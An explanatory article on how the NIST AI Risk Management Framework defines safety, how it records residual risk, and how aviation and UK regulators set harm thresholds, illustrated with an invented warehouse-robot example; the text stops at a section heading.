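# Safety of AI systems under defined conditions: design, thresholds of harm and the documentation of residual risk

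## What the definition of a safe AI system says

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, released it in January 2023 for organizations that design, buy or use AI systems of any kind. The framework lists safety as one of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system.

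An organization that calls its system safe has to know which harms count, in what circumstances, and how much risk may remain once every safeguard is in place. NIST's definition of safety does much to specify which harms count. It does not address how much risk may remain, so organizations have to determine that from elsewhere in the framework, the law or their own judgment.

### Where the wording comes from

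According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on the seven characteristics, an AI system used "under defined conditions" should not "lead to a state" in which people's lives or health, their property or the environment are "endangered". NIST took this definition from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a short vocabulary of trustworthiness by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

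The sentence is much older than the framework and comes from general software engineering. The vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), credits ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207:2017, a standard for running software projects. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2024), an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, quotes a 1998 standard, ISO/IEC 15026, that has the same wording except for the opening. That standard defined safety as "the expectation that a system does not" lead to such a state. In 2022, ISO and IEC changed the opening to call safety a "property of a system".

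That edit made the claim stronger. People can reasonably expect something of a system and still turn out to be wrong, but a single counterexample refutes the claim that a system has a property. NIST then put "should" in front, which turned the description into a demand. In its *Comment to NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, welcomed the ISO definitions as an improvement on an earlier draft.

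### Harm, hazard and risk in a warehouse

The basic terms related to the definition are harm, hazard and risk, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical robot that carries pallets through aisles where people also walk. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment, such as a crushed foot or a toppled rack. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, in this case the robot moving unexpectedly. *Risk* is the likelihood of the harmful event combined with the severity of its consequences. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this idea to Abraham de Moivre, who in 1711 defined risk as, in effect, the expected value of harm. It adds that engineers often work out risk from hazards, giving each a likelihood and a severity.

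Briand (2010), in lecture slides on software safety, splits the risk from a machine of this sort into parts: the chance of an unexpected movement, the chance that a person is in the way, the chance that the person has no time to move, and the severity of the worst outcome. Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. A warehouse runs 50 robots for 4,000 hours a year each, or 200,000 robot-hours. A robot lurches without warning once in 1,000 hours. On one such occasion in 20 somebody is within reach, and one time in five that person fails to get clear. The chance of an injury in any robot-hour is then

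1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/100,000

which comes to two injuries a year across the warehouse. Severity still has to go in, since two bruised shins a year and two deaths a year are equally likely here and are very different risks.

*Risk treatment* is what the company does about this risk. It can avoid the risk by keeping people out of the aisles, reduce it with slower motors or better sensors, transfer it to an insurer, who pays for injuries but doesn't prevent them, or accept it. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after treatment. If the company fits a scanner that cuts the power when someone comes near, and the scanner works 19 times in 20, the residual risk is one injury in ten years, compared with twenty injuries before. That figure depends on the scanner failing at random. If the scanner mostly misses people who are crouching, and they are slow to get out of the way, the true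 figure is higher.

The last term is *risk tolerance*, which NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), an earlier chapter of the framework, defines as an organization's readiness to bear a risk to achieve its objectives. A company that tolerates one bruise every five years can keep these robots running, but a company that tolerates only one every fifty years needs another safeguard for the same robots.

### "Under defined conditions"

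The words "under defined conditions" make every claim of safety conditional. A claim that a robot is safe at walking pace, on a dry floor and among trained staff does not cover its use on a wet loading ramp among visiting truck drivers.

Electronic Design, a trade magazine for engineers, gives an example from aviation. If an airplane can stay in the air for no more than about ten hours, the designers of its flight controller can count on a restart at least that often and concentrate on making the controller dependable for ten hours plus a margin. The claim that the controller is dependable no longer holds if it is used in an aircraft that flies for longer, even if its code is unchanged. The magazine advises writing such limits into a safety manual that accompanies the system.

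ISO and IEC give little guidance on which conditions to state. In the same vocabulary, their entry for reliability has notes explaining that conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the surroundings and maintenance, and that users should always state the unit of time or distance. The entry for safety has no such notes. A maker could therefore satisfy the definition with conditions so narrow that the claim of safety is worthless, such as "safe as long as nobody enters the aisle".

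NIST closes part of this gap in its passage on robustness, a component of the "valid and reliable" characteristic. It says there that a system should minimize potential harm to people even in a setting its makers did not expect. The US Department of Homeland Security went further in its guidelines for operators of infrastructure such as power grids and pipelines. *MITIGATING AI RISK* repeats the NIST definition and adds that safety involves reducing the possibility of unexpected harms. This matters more for AI than for the software of 1998 because, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the data used to train AI systems can change over time, sometimes significantly and without warning. The actual conditions can therefore come to differ from the documented ones.

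### "Lead to a state"

Under the NIST definition, a state that endangers people counts as unsafe whether or not anyone gets hurt. Chris Johnson, in lecture slides for computing students, quotes a definition that counts only injuries, the engineer Nancy Leveson's "freedom from accidents or losses", and asks about incidents. In the warehouse without scanners, a robot lurches with somebody in reach ten times a year. Two of those people are injured and eight step aside. Only the two injuries count under Leveson's definition, but all ten events count under NIST's, so near misses are evidence too. The NIST definition also fits the way safety engineers already work. A Gresham College lecture describes hazard analysis as an attempt to identify all the dangerous states a system could get into.

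"Lead to" is also broad. A program that sorts emergency patients has no physical contact with them, but if it puts someone having a heart attack at the back of the queue, it has led to a state in which that person's life is in danger.

The definition's weak point is the word "endangered". Johnson asks in the slides whether the word is subjective, and it very likely is. Someone half a meter from a lurching robot is in danger, but most people would disagree if that person were ten meters away. The definition gives no distance, probability or severity to settle the question.

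### Four protected things

The definition covers only danger to life, health, property and the environment. Elsewhere NIST uses a broader idea of harm. *Framing Risk* includes threats to civil liberties and rights, and counts groups, communities, organizations and society among those who can be harmed. A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their race does serious harm but is probably safe by this definition. NIST deals with that harm under fairness, and with leaks of personal data under privacy, which are separate characteristics on its list of seven. "Safe" in this vocabulary therefore doesn't mean "harmless". Organizations also differ in what they include in the definition. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers has nearly the same sentence in its glossary, but its version protects "human life, economics or environment", which adds economics and leaves out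 health.

The definition in NIST's *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022) also required that a system not "cause physical or psychological harm", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine repeated that wording to its clients in *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). The draft credited the words to TS 5723, but neither the published TS 5723 nor the final framework contains them, so NIST was most likely correcting a quotation. On any ordinary understanding of health, the final definition still covers a chatbot that deepens a user's depression, and it certainly covers one that contributes to a suicide. But without the deleted words, it is doubtful whether it covers distress that stops short of illness. There is an argument for leaving such distress out. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony openparliament.ca records, objected to another definition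 of harm that included psychological harm with no calibration and no test for it.

Hacking is harder to classify. ISO and IEC define security separately, as resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts meant to damage a system, and NIST also lists it apart from safety. But the definition of safety has no clause about causes. If an intruder takes over a warehouse robot and steers it at a worker, whether this counts against the robot's safety depends on whether the defined conditions include an intruder on the network. A maker who excludes intruders from those conditions can still call the robot safe. The same reasoning applies when the AI system does the hacking. Shutting down a hospital's computers endangers life and health. Deleting a company's files endangers property if files count as property, but copying them may not endanger anything the definition lists. People who handle incidents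 seem to rely less on the distinction between safety and security. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report that covers attacks on AI systems together with harms from misuse and malfunction.

### The missing threshold

The NIST sentence gives no numerical threshold and has no word, such as "tolerable", that implies one. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which the same two standards bodies wrote for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. To apply that definition, someone must first decide how much risk is tolerable. An older software quality standard, ISO/IEC 9126-1, similarly referred to "acceptable levels of risk", as quoted in the glossary of the software company Squoring.

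The warehouse robots with scanners are safe under Guide 51's definition if one injury in ten years is tolerable, and they stop being safe if someone lowers that limit. They are unsafe under a strict reading of NIST's definition, whatever limit is set, because about once every two years a robot still lurches with a person in reach and the scanner fails.

Hardly any useful machine would count as safe under the strict reading, and NIST can't intend it. *Framing Risk* warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", because some incidents and failures will happen anyway. "Endangered" must therefore mean endangered beyond some degree, which the definition doesn't set. In the framework, that degree depends on risk tolerance, which NIST explicitly declines to prescribe. Organizations should follow the limits set by laws, regulators or their industry, and where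 there are none, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own. NIST connects safety with risk tolerance only in a later numbered outcome, where it asks for a system that is safe and whose residual risk stays within the tolerance.

Guide 51 is clearer on this point because its use of "safe" always implies that somebody has set a limit, while the NIST wording lets an organization write "safe" without stating one. Commenting for the consultancy Avanade, Chris McClean wrote that the 2022 draft of the NIST framework seemed to suggest that organizations without an established tolerance might not benefit from it, and asked for simple guidance on establishing one. The final text still states that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where questions of tolerance remain unresolved.

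NIST sets one outer limit, though without figures. It says development and deployment should stop safely when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the organization can manage the risks sufficiently. Below that limit, the organization decides how much risk to tolerate, even though NIST acknowledges that residual risk falls directly on users and other affected people.

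### What NIST advises

NIST lists four practices that improve safe operation:

- responsible design, development and deployment;
- clear information for deployers, the organizations that put a system to use, about how to use it responsibly;
- responsible decisions by deployers and end users;
- explanations and records of risks, drawn from evidence of actual incidents.

Much of this lies outside the machine. The practice concerning incidents was also added after the August 2022 draft. That draft also lacked the rule that risks of serious injury or death deserve the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. Under this rule, a warehouse must give priority to a pallet that could fall on somebody once in a century over boxes that its robots scratch every day, even though the scratched boxes may cost more per year on average.

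NIST points to methods such as simulation and testing in the setting of use, real-time monitoring, and the ability to shut a system down, modify it or have a human step in. It also advises organizations to learn from transportation and healthcare, and to align with existing safety guidelines in their own sector.

### Where the framework stands

NIST released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on January 26, 2023, according to the agency's main page on the subject. It had worked on the text for 18 months with more than 240 organizations. Version 1.0 is now under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these appears in the passage on safety, so that instruction gives no reason to change the definition. NIST had published no revised text by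 early December 2026, so the 2023 wording still stood. The source of the definition, ISO/IEC TS 5723, could also change because ISO/IEC closed a review of it in December 2025, but the 2022 edition remains in print.

The vocabulary around the framework has already changed. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). NIST announced that it was updating its communications to match, and its program page now uses "SI" nearly everywhere it used to have "AI", including in a reference to the laboratory's 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research". The new term does not indicate how capable a system is. In NIST's documents, an SI incident can involve ordinary AI software, and Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for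 now.

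## How the NIST framework records residual risk

NIST divides its framework into 72 numbered outcomes, short statements of what an organization should have done or written down. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts them into four functions: GOVERN for policies and responsibilities, MAP for a system's setting and possible effects, MEASURE for testing, and MANAGE for decisions and follow-up. Sixteen of the outcomes directly concern residual risk. A companion guide, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome.

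In this version of the warehouse robot example, a manufacturer sells the robots to a warehouse company, which makes that company the deployer. The manufacturer has to record one risk, that a robot moves without warning and hits somebody.

### Mapping the risk

Under MAP 1.1, the manufacturer documents the robot's intended uses, its expected users, the places where it will work and the assumptions behind these. These records specify the "defined conditions" in the definition of safety. MAP 3.3 covers scope, meaning the particular jobs the manufacturer will vouch for given what the robot can do. The intended use might be warehouse work in general, while the scope is limited to dry indoor aisles and loads under 800 kilograms.

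MAP 2.2 covers the system's knowledge limits, meaning the conditions under which its outputs are no longer reliable. NIST asks for enough detail to help people make decisions and act on them. For example, a shift manager can act on a warning that the system "often misses people who are crouching", but not on one that it "may be inaccurate in some conditions".

The manufacturer states its risk tolerances under MAP 1.5. It should do this before it has any test results, since it could otherwise choose a limit its robot already meets. NIST doesn't require this order. It expects most users to start with MAP once their policies are in place, but lets them carry out the functions in any order they find useful.

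MAP 5.1 is the first estimate of the risk itself, with a likelihood and a magnitude for each impact. NIST lists expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback as sources, "or other data". Because of the "or", a manufacturer that relies on expected use alone still satisfies the wording, but this would be unwise because incident reports are a good source of hazards the designers never thought of. A report of a similar robot hitting a worker who had crouched to pick up a label gives the manufacturer a reason to test for crouching, even if it doesn't show how often this happens.

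By this point, according to NIST, the manufacturer should know enough for an initial decision on whether to go ahead at all.

### Measuring the risk

Under MEASURE 1.1, the manufacturer chooses its metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risks that it will not or cannot measure. NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, suggests explaining why each of these risks was not measured and listing the metrics that the manufacturer considered but did not use. Without a record of the unmeasured risks, a reader can't distinguish a risk that the manufacturer found to be small from one that nobody examined.

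MEASURE 2.3 and 2.5 are about whether test results will hold in real use. The manufacturer has to show the robot's performance in conditions like those in the deployer's warehouse and document how far the results generalize. In the Playbook, NIST suggests recording every difference between the test setting and the place of use and logging any attempt to use the system outside its valid range. It also warns that tests on stored data or in simulation can only predict impacts from an approximation of how people will use the system.

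MEASURE 2.6 is the outcome that joins safety to residual risk. The manufacturer must demonstrate that the robot is safe, that its residual risk doesn't exceed the tolerance, and that it can fail safely, particularly when someone operates it beyond its knowledge limits. Failing safely means reaching a state that endangers nobody. A robot that stops dead with a pallet tilting over an aisle has not failed safely. The Playbook's suggested actions for this outcome are to:

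- run simulations and data tests before live ones;
- stress-test the system under likely strains, such as heavy load or gradually changing data, and beyond its known limits;
- recreate the conditions of past incidents and near misses, and measure how the system performs in them;
- try "chaos engineering", which means subjecting the system to extreme conditions on purpose to see how it responds;
- document the conditions in which the system has failed safely, and work to widen them;
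- monitor the system in real time, and rehearse and time the response to incidents;
- collect safety statistics, such as injuries and downtime, and keep comparing them with the tolerance.

Tests modeled on past incidents are efficient. Years might pass before a robot lurches at a crouching worker, but a tester can put a crouching dummy in front of the scanner 200 times in a day. Such a test shows how well the safeguard works when needed, but not how often workers crouch near robots, so the manufacturer also needs hours of ordinary operation.

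The NIST framework sets no standard of proof for "demonstrated". It calls for measures of uncertainty alongside test results, and the Playbook mentions confidence intervals, but neither document specifies a confidence level or an amount of testing. One manufacturer could therefore claim to have demonstrated safety after 1,000 hours without an injury, while another might wait for a million hours.

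The numbering also differs slightly from the order of the work. Residual risk exists only after treatment, and the manufacturer doesn't choose a treatment until MANAGE 1.3. It therefore has to go through the process at least twice, measuring the risk, treating it, and then measuring what is left. NIST does say that the process should be iterative.

### Deciding and following up

MANAGE 1.1 covers whether development or deployment should proceed. *Manage*, another chapter of NIST's Playbook, recommends weighing the system's risks against its benefits and notes that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem. MANAGE 1.2 prioritizes the risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. The Playbook lists risks to physical safety among those to deal with first. MANAGE 1.3 covers how to treat each high-priority risk.

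MANAGE 1.4 covers the record of residual risk itself, and NIST suggests three actions for it in the Playbook. The organization should document residual risks in its response plans, marking those it has accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. It should set up a procedure for disclosing the risks to downstream organizations and people, and it should inform those recipients of the requirements for safe operation, the known limitations and any suggested warning labels.

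MANAGE 1.4 covers risks to "downstream acquirers" and "end users". This omits the people a robot is most likely to hit, such as visiting truck drivers and most of the staff who walk the aisles, because they have neither bought the robot nor used it. A careful manufacturer would include these bystanders anyway, since NIST acknowledges elsewhere that they also bear residual risk.

MANAGE 4 continues the record after the system is sold. It covers monitoring, user feedback, ways to override or retire the system, and telling affected communities about incidents and errors. The Playbook adds a database of errors and near misses, a database of changes to the system, and the sharing of near misses with incident databases and with organizations that run similar systems. The database of changes matters because, if an update alters how the robot steers, the hours it ran safely on the old software are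 weaker evidence about the new version.

### Two definitions of residual risk

The NIST framework defines residual risk in two ways. Its chapter on framing risk defines it as "risk remaining after risk treatment", a definition taken from ISO Guide 73, a risk management vocabulary. MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Manufacturers can record the same facts differently depending on which definition they follow.

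Suppose the robots carry two risks, collision and battery fire. The manufacturer has treated the collision risk by adding a scanner, which reduces injuries from two a year to one in ten years. It estimates one battery fire in 50 years and has accepted that risk without treating it. Under the Guide 73 definition, the record contains both the fire risk and the remaining collision risk. On a literal reading of MANAGE 1.4, the manufacturer has mitigated the collision risk, so the record contains only the fire risk, and the warehouse company wouldn't learn about the remaining collision risk, which is larger.

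The Playbook's wording is closer to the literal reading of "unmitigated". It describes residual risks as those an organization has chosen to accept or transfer, along with those given "minimal mitigation". This leaves out risks with strong but imperfect safeguards, and many of the worst risks are in this group because they get strong safeguards. On a more generous reading, "unmitigated" means the part of each risk that mitigation has not removed, and both definitions cover the same items.

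For an insured company, residual risk can be smaller under Guide 73's definition than under the Playbook's. Transferring a risk is one way of treating it, so under Guide 73 a company with good insurance might record only the costs its insurer won't cover. The Playbook counts the transferred risk as residual. The Playbook's definition is better here because insurance doesn't make an injury to the worker's foot less likely or less severe.

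The word "sum" is also a problem because different kinds of harm can't be added without a common unit. A year of operation might cause 0.1 injuries, $4,000 of broken stock and an hour of leaked camera footage, and somebody would have to put a price on injuries and privacy to get a total. Even injuries are hard to add together, because a hundred bruises are not equivalent to a death.

Probabilities are also hard to add. If a collision and a fire each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, simple addition gives a 20% chance of at least one. The correct figure is 19% if the two are independent. It is 10% if the same electrical fault always causes both, but then they happen together, which is worse than either alone. Expected numbers of events can be added even when the events share causes, but the total is useful only if the events are of the same kind. A risk that the manufacturer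 listed as unmeasured under MEASURE 1.1 has no number, so it counts as zero in any sum.

Companies still need a way to compare unlike risks when they divide up a budget. In October 2026, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft guide that promotes expressing technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". The draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), explains how the risk registers of individual units can feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. This makes sense for executives, but it measures harm to the enterprise, so a broken foot is counted as a compensation claim, a lost shift and perhaps bad publicity. For the people exposed to the robots, a list that shows each risk separately with its own limit is more informative. The wording of MAP 1.5 allows for such a list, since it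 refers to "risk tolerances" in the plural.

### A completed record for the warehouse robot

In the invented record below, the manufacturer tolerates one injury per 100,000 operating hours. Its testers have run the robots for 60,000 hours without an injury. The record covers injuries from bruises to broken bones. Deaths and permanent disabilities would need a separate record with a stricter limit.

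| Outcome | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.1 | Uses and settings | Moving pallets indoors, in aisles where trained staff also walk |
| MAP 1.5 | Tolerance | One injury per 100,000 operating hours. The manufacturer's board set this before testing began |
| MAP 2.2 | Knowledge limits | The scanner often misses people who are crouching, and is unreliable over wet floors |
| MAP 3.3 | Scope | Dry, marked aisles; walking pace; loads up to 800 kg. No loading ramps and no visitors |
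| MAP 5.1 | Likelihood and magnitude | One injury per 2 million hours by calculation, if the scanner misses people at random. Bruises to broken bones. Sources: design figures and two public reports of similar robots hitting crouching workers |
| MEASURE 1.1 | Unmeasured risks | Whether staff grow careless around the robots. The tests were too short to show this |
| MEASURE 2.3 and 2.5 | Tests in conditions like those of use | 60,000 hours in one working warehouse with no injuries. 95% upper bound: about one injury per 20,000 hours. Day shifts only, so the result does not extend to night work |
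| MEASURE 2.6 | Safety demonstration | Not yet achieved for shared aisles. The upper bound is five times the tolerance. The scanner missed a crouching dummy in 30 of 200 staged tests. The robot stopped safely in all 100 simulated power faults |
| MANAGE 1.1 | Decision | Sell for use in aisles closed to people. Do not sell for shared aisles yet |
| MANAGE 1.2 | Priority | High, because the risk is one of physical injury |
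| MANAGE 1.3 | Response | Avoid the risk with locked gates; reduce it with the scanner; continue testing in shared aisles |
| MANAGE 1.4 | Residual risk | Closed aisles: somebody gets past a gate and the scanner misses them; rate unknown. Shared test aisles: the tests do not rule out one injury per 20,000 hours |
| GOVERN 2.3 | Who accepts the risk | The manufacturer's chief operating officer, for 12 months. The warehouse company's site director signs for the site |
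| MANAGE 1.4 | Notice to the deployer | "Use only behind locked gates, on dry floors. The scanner can miss a crouching person. Nobody was hurt in 60,000 test hours in shared aisles, but that is too few to show that our injury limit is met there. At 200,000 hours a year, the limit allows two injuries a year, and the tests do not rule out ten." |
| MANAGE 4 | Monitoring | The warehouse company reports every unexpected movement within 24 hours. The manufacturer reviews the record monthly and after each software update. Any injury reopens the decision |

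The 95% upper bound is the highest injury rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no injuries in the test. It is roughly three divided by the number of injury-free hours, so 60,000 hours give a bound of one injury per 20,000 hours. To lower the bound to the tolerance, the testers need about 300,000 injury-free hours, 240,000 more than they have. A test fleet of 50 robots, each running 4,000 hours a year, would take more than 14 months to run the additional hours.

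This result is compatible with the calculated rate of one injury in 2 million hours, which is 20 times lower than the tolerated rate, but also with a rate five times higher than the tolerated one. It does not mean that the robots are dangerous, but the dummy tests are a reason for the manufacturer not to rely on the calculation and start selling the robots for shared aisles.

The calculation assumes that the scanner misses one person in 20 and that four out of five people get clear of a lurching robot on their own. With a crouching dummy, the scanner missed 15% of the time. On the design figures, a robot lurches with somebody in reach once in 20,000 hours (the match with the test bound is a coincidence). If all those people were crouching and none of them could get clear, the rate would be

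1/20,000 × 0.15 ≈ 1/133,000

which is 15 times the original estimate and only just inside the tolerance. Most people in an aisle are standing, so the truth is probably much better than that. But the estimate depends heavily on an assumption about posture, and a record that gave only the figure of one in 2 million would hide this.

The notice to the deployer gives the rates in injuries per year because a warehouse manager is unlikely to think in operating hours. NIST warns that a system's developer and deployer may use risk metrics that don't align. Naming the person who accepts the risk goes beyond what NIST requires. GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk, but none of the framework's outcomes requires a signature.

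### What NIST leaves to the organization

NIST requires no set format, so a manufacturer could write "collision risk: low, accepted" in place of the whole table and still say it had followed MANAGE 1.4. NIST says its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that organizations may select from among the outcomes. As a result, a warehouse company choosing between two robots may receive two records it can't compare.

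Manufacturers also have no duty to publish residual risks. The Playbook only suggests disclosing them to deployers, and a manufacturer can do so under a confidentiality agreement. A second manufacturer that uses the same scanner might never hear about the crouching problem, and the staff who walk the aisles wouldn't either unless their employer told them.

The tolerance is a bigger problem than the paperwork. The manufacturer decides how many injuries are tolerable, even though it earns money from each robot, pays for each safeguard, and leaves other people to suffer the injuries. If its board raised the tolerance to one injury per 20,000 hours, the existing 60,000 hours of testing would be just enough to meet it, with no change to the robot. A dated record would at least show the change to anyone allowed to read it.

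NIST offers a partial remedy in MEASURE 1.3, which calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who didn't build the system. A company can therefore meet it using only its own staff. MEASURE 1.3 also provides for consulting affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance for risk can decide that it has little need to consult the people at risk.

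NIST justifies this flexibility by arguing that acceptable risk is "highly contextual". A single injury limit, for example, would make no sense for warehouse robots, hospital software and chatbots alike. Some industries may also already have their own definitions of harm or their own rules on documentation and disclosure, and NIST wants the framework to add to existing risk practices and to cope with new risks as they emerge. It also notes that there is no consensus yet on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that small organizations may face different difficulties from large ones.

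These are good reasons not to prescribe the numbers, but much weaker reasons not to prescribe which fields manufacturers must fill in. A standard form could require every manufacturer to state its tolerance, its test hours, its upper bound and the person who accepted the risk, without dictating the answers. NIST took a step in that direction in July 2026, when it released draft guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation, and it took comments until mid-September. It still favors tailored testing, however. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American standards institute ANSI, describes an August draft with a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests.

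### Adoption and effect

There is little public evidence on how many organizations follow the framework, and even less on whether it prevents harm. NIST's main page links to examples of organizations that use the framework, but does not give the number of users or any change in injuries or incidents. The examples show that the framework is usable, but they come from organizations with work to present, so they are a poor guide to what the rest are doing.

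Showing that such records have an effect would require a comparison, for instance of injury rates at similar warehouses with and without them, or at the same warehouses before and after the records were introduced. Even that would be hard to interpret, because companies that choose to keep such records are probably more careful to begin with. NIST says that using its framework will not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management needs.

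### Laws that refer to the framework

Some US states have tried to encourage use of the framework by giving it legal weight. The best-known attempt was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since repealed and replaced, which required deployers to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people. According to a law firm's summary, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), deployers could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk management program consistent with the NIST framework.

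Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on May 14, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law drops the risk management and impact assessment requirements. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reports that the law also drops the duty of reasonable care and the affirmative defenses. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a court challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

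One part of the replacement law resembles MANAGE 1.4 but is legally binding. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must give deployers documentation of a system's known limitations, its risks and the uses to avoid, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. In discrimination cases, developers are generally not liable when a deployer goes outside the documented use, so developers have a reason to define that use carefully. The law applies to automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and insurance, so it would not cover the warehouse robot.

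Texas has a narrower provision, in force since January 1, 2026. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, protects a company from liability for a violation it discovers through internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. The profile is a 2024 supplement on systems that generate text, images and other content. The protection can be valuable, since penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation the company can't cure. But the chapter mostly prohibits deliberate conduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide, and an accidental collision in a warehouse doesn't violate it. A good record could still matter, because after a complaint the attorney general may demand a system's performance metrics, its known limitations and a description of how the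 company monitors it.

Montana comes closest to addressing physical safety. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a deployer whose AI system controls critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the NIST framework or another recognized one. The duty is weak because the deployer writes the policy after deploying the system, too late to inform the decision to deploy, and has to consider a framework but not follow it. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed from the original bill a requirement that operators be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time.

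The Texas and Montana laws both refer to the latest version of the NIST documents. Montana's law will therefore change in meaning, without a state vote, when NIST finishes revising the framework, and a new edition of the profile would change the Texas law in the same way. Congress may also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that a draft Senate bill would do so and create a duty of care for AI companies. Whether federal law would preempt state laws was still unsettled in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covered a privacy group that has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since December 2025.

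## How much harm is acceptable, and who decides

NIST leaves risk tolerance to be set by laws, industries and organizations, except that it says development and deployment should cease while a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels". This rule covers emergencies, but it doesn't help a robot manufacturer choose between a limit of one injury per 100,000 operating hours and one per million hours.

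Several industries and legislatures have set thresholds that an organization must follow or could borrow. They are based on different measures, so the same system can pass one and fail another.

### Fixed failure rates

For large passenger aircraft, regulators limit each catastrophic failure condition to an average of one occurrence per billion flight hours. A failure condition is a specific way the aircraft's systems can go wrong, such as losing all flight controls, and it is catastrophic if it would probably bring the aircraft down. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, "extremely improbable" in the rules means roughly this rate.

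Regulators derived the figure from the accident record. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the remaining step. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that can cause a fatal accident, so each one gets a hundredth of the total:

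1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit therefore reflects what aviation had already achieved, and nobody had to work out how many deaths are morally tolerable. It also assumes that an aircraft has 100 such conditions, which is a round number. An aircraft with 300, all at the limit, would crash three times as often as intended.

A limit of one failure per billion flight hours still allows for crashes in a large fleet. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) averages the rate over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, as its *AC 25.1309-1B* explains. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours. One failure condition at that limit would cause 0.06 crashes on average, and 100 such conditions would cause six.

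Regulators don't rely on failure probabilities alone. Sassofia notes that designers must assume any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability rules, because evacuations depend on too many factors for anyone to determine a probability. It accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

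That exemption is a better precedent for most AI than the one-in-a-billion figure. Flight hours alone could never confirm such a low rate, so aircraft manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and the chance that a chatbot gives dangerous advice depends heavily on what people ask it.

### Limits on each person's risk

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, starts with the risk to the individual. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where major accidents are possible, describes three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

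HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for nearly all workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the public. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups. The limit is stricter for the public because other people impose the risk on them, while workers are paid. A risk of 1 in a million is tiny compared with the ordinary yearly risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 over a lifetime.

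In the middle region, a company must keep adding safeguards even after it is under the limit, until the next one isn't reasonably practicable. HSE says the courts have given little guidance on what this means, and relies on *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a case about a mine road with an unsecured roof. The court held that "it is the risk that has to be weighed against the measures necessary". A company may leave out a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

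With scanners, the warehouse robots injure one person in ten years. Suppose that a second set of scanners would prevent that injury and cost £80,000 over the same period, and that the company values a prevented injury at £50,000. On an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the company would not buy the second set. Under the ALARP test it probably should, because £80,000 is not grossly more than £50,000.

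This duty gives companies a reason to do better than a fixed limit, which the limit alone does not. But it works only if someone other than the company checks the calculations, since a company that valued an injury at £5,000 would reach the opposite answer.

### Comparison with a human

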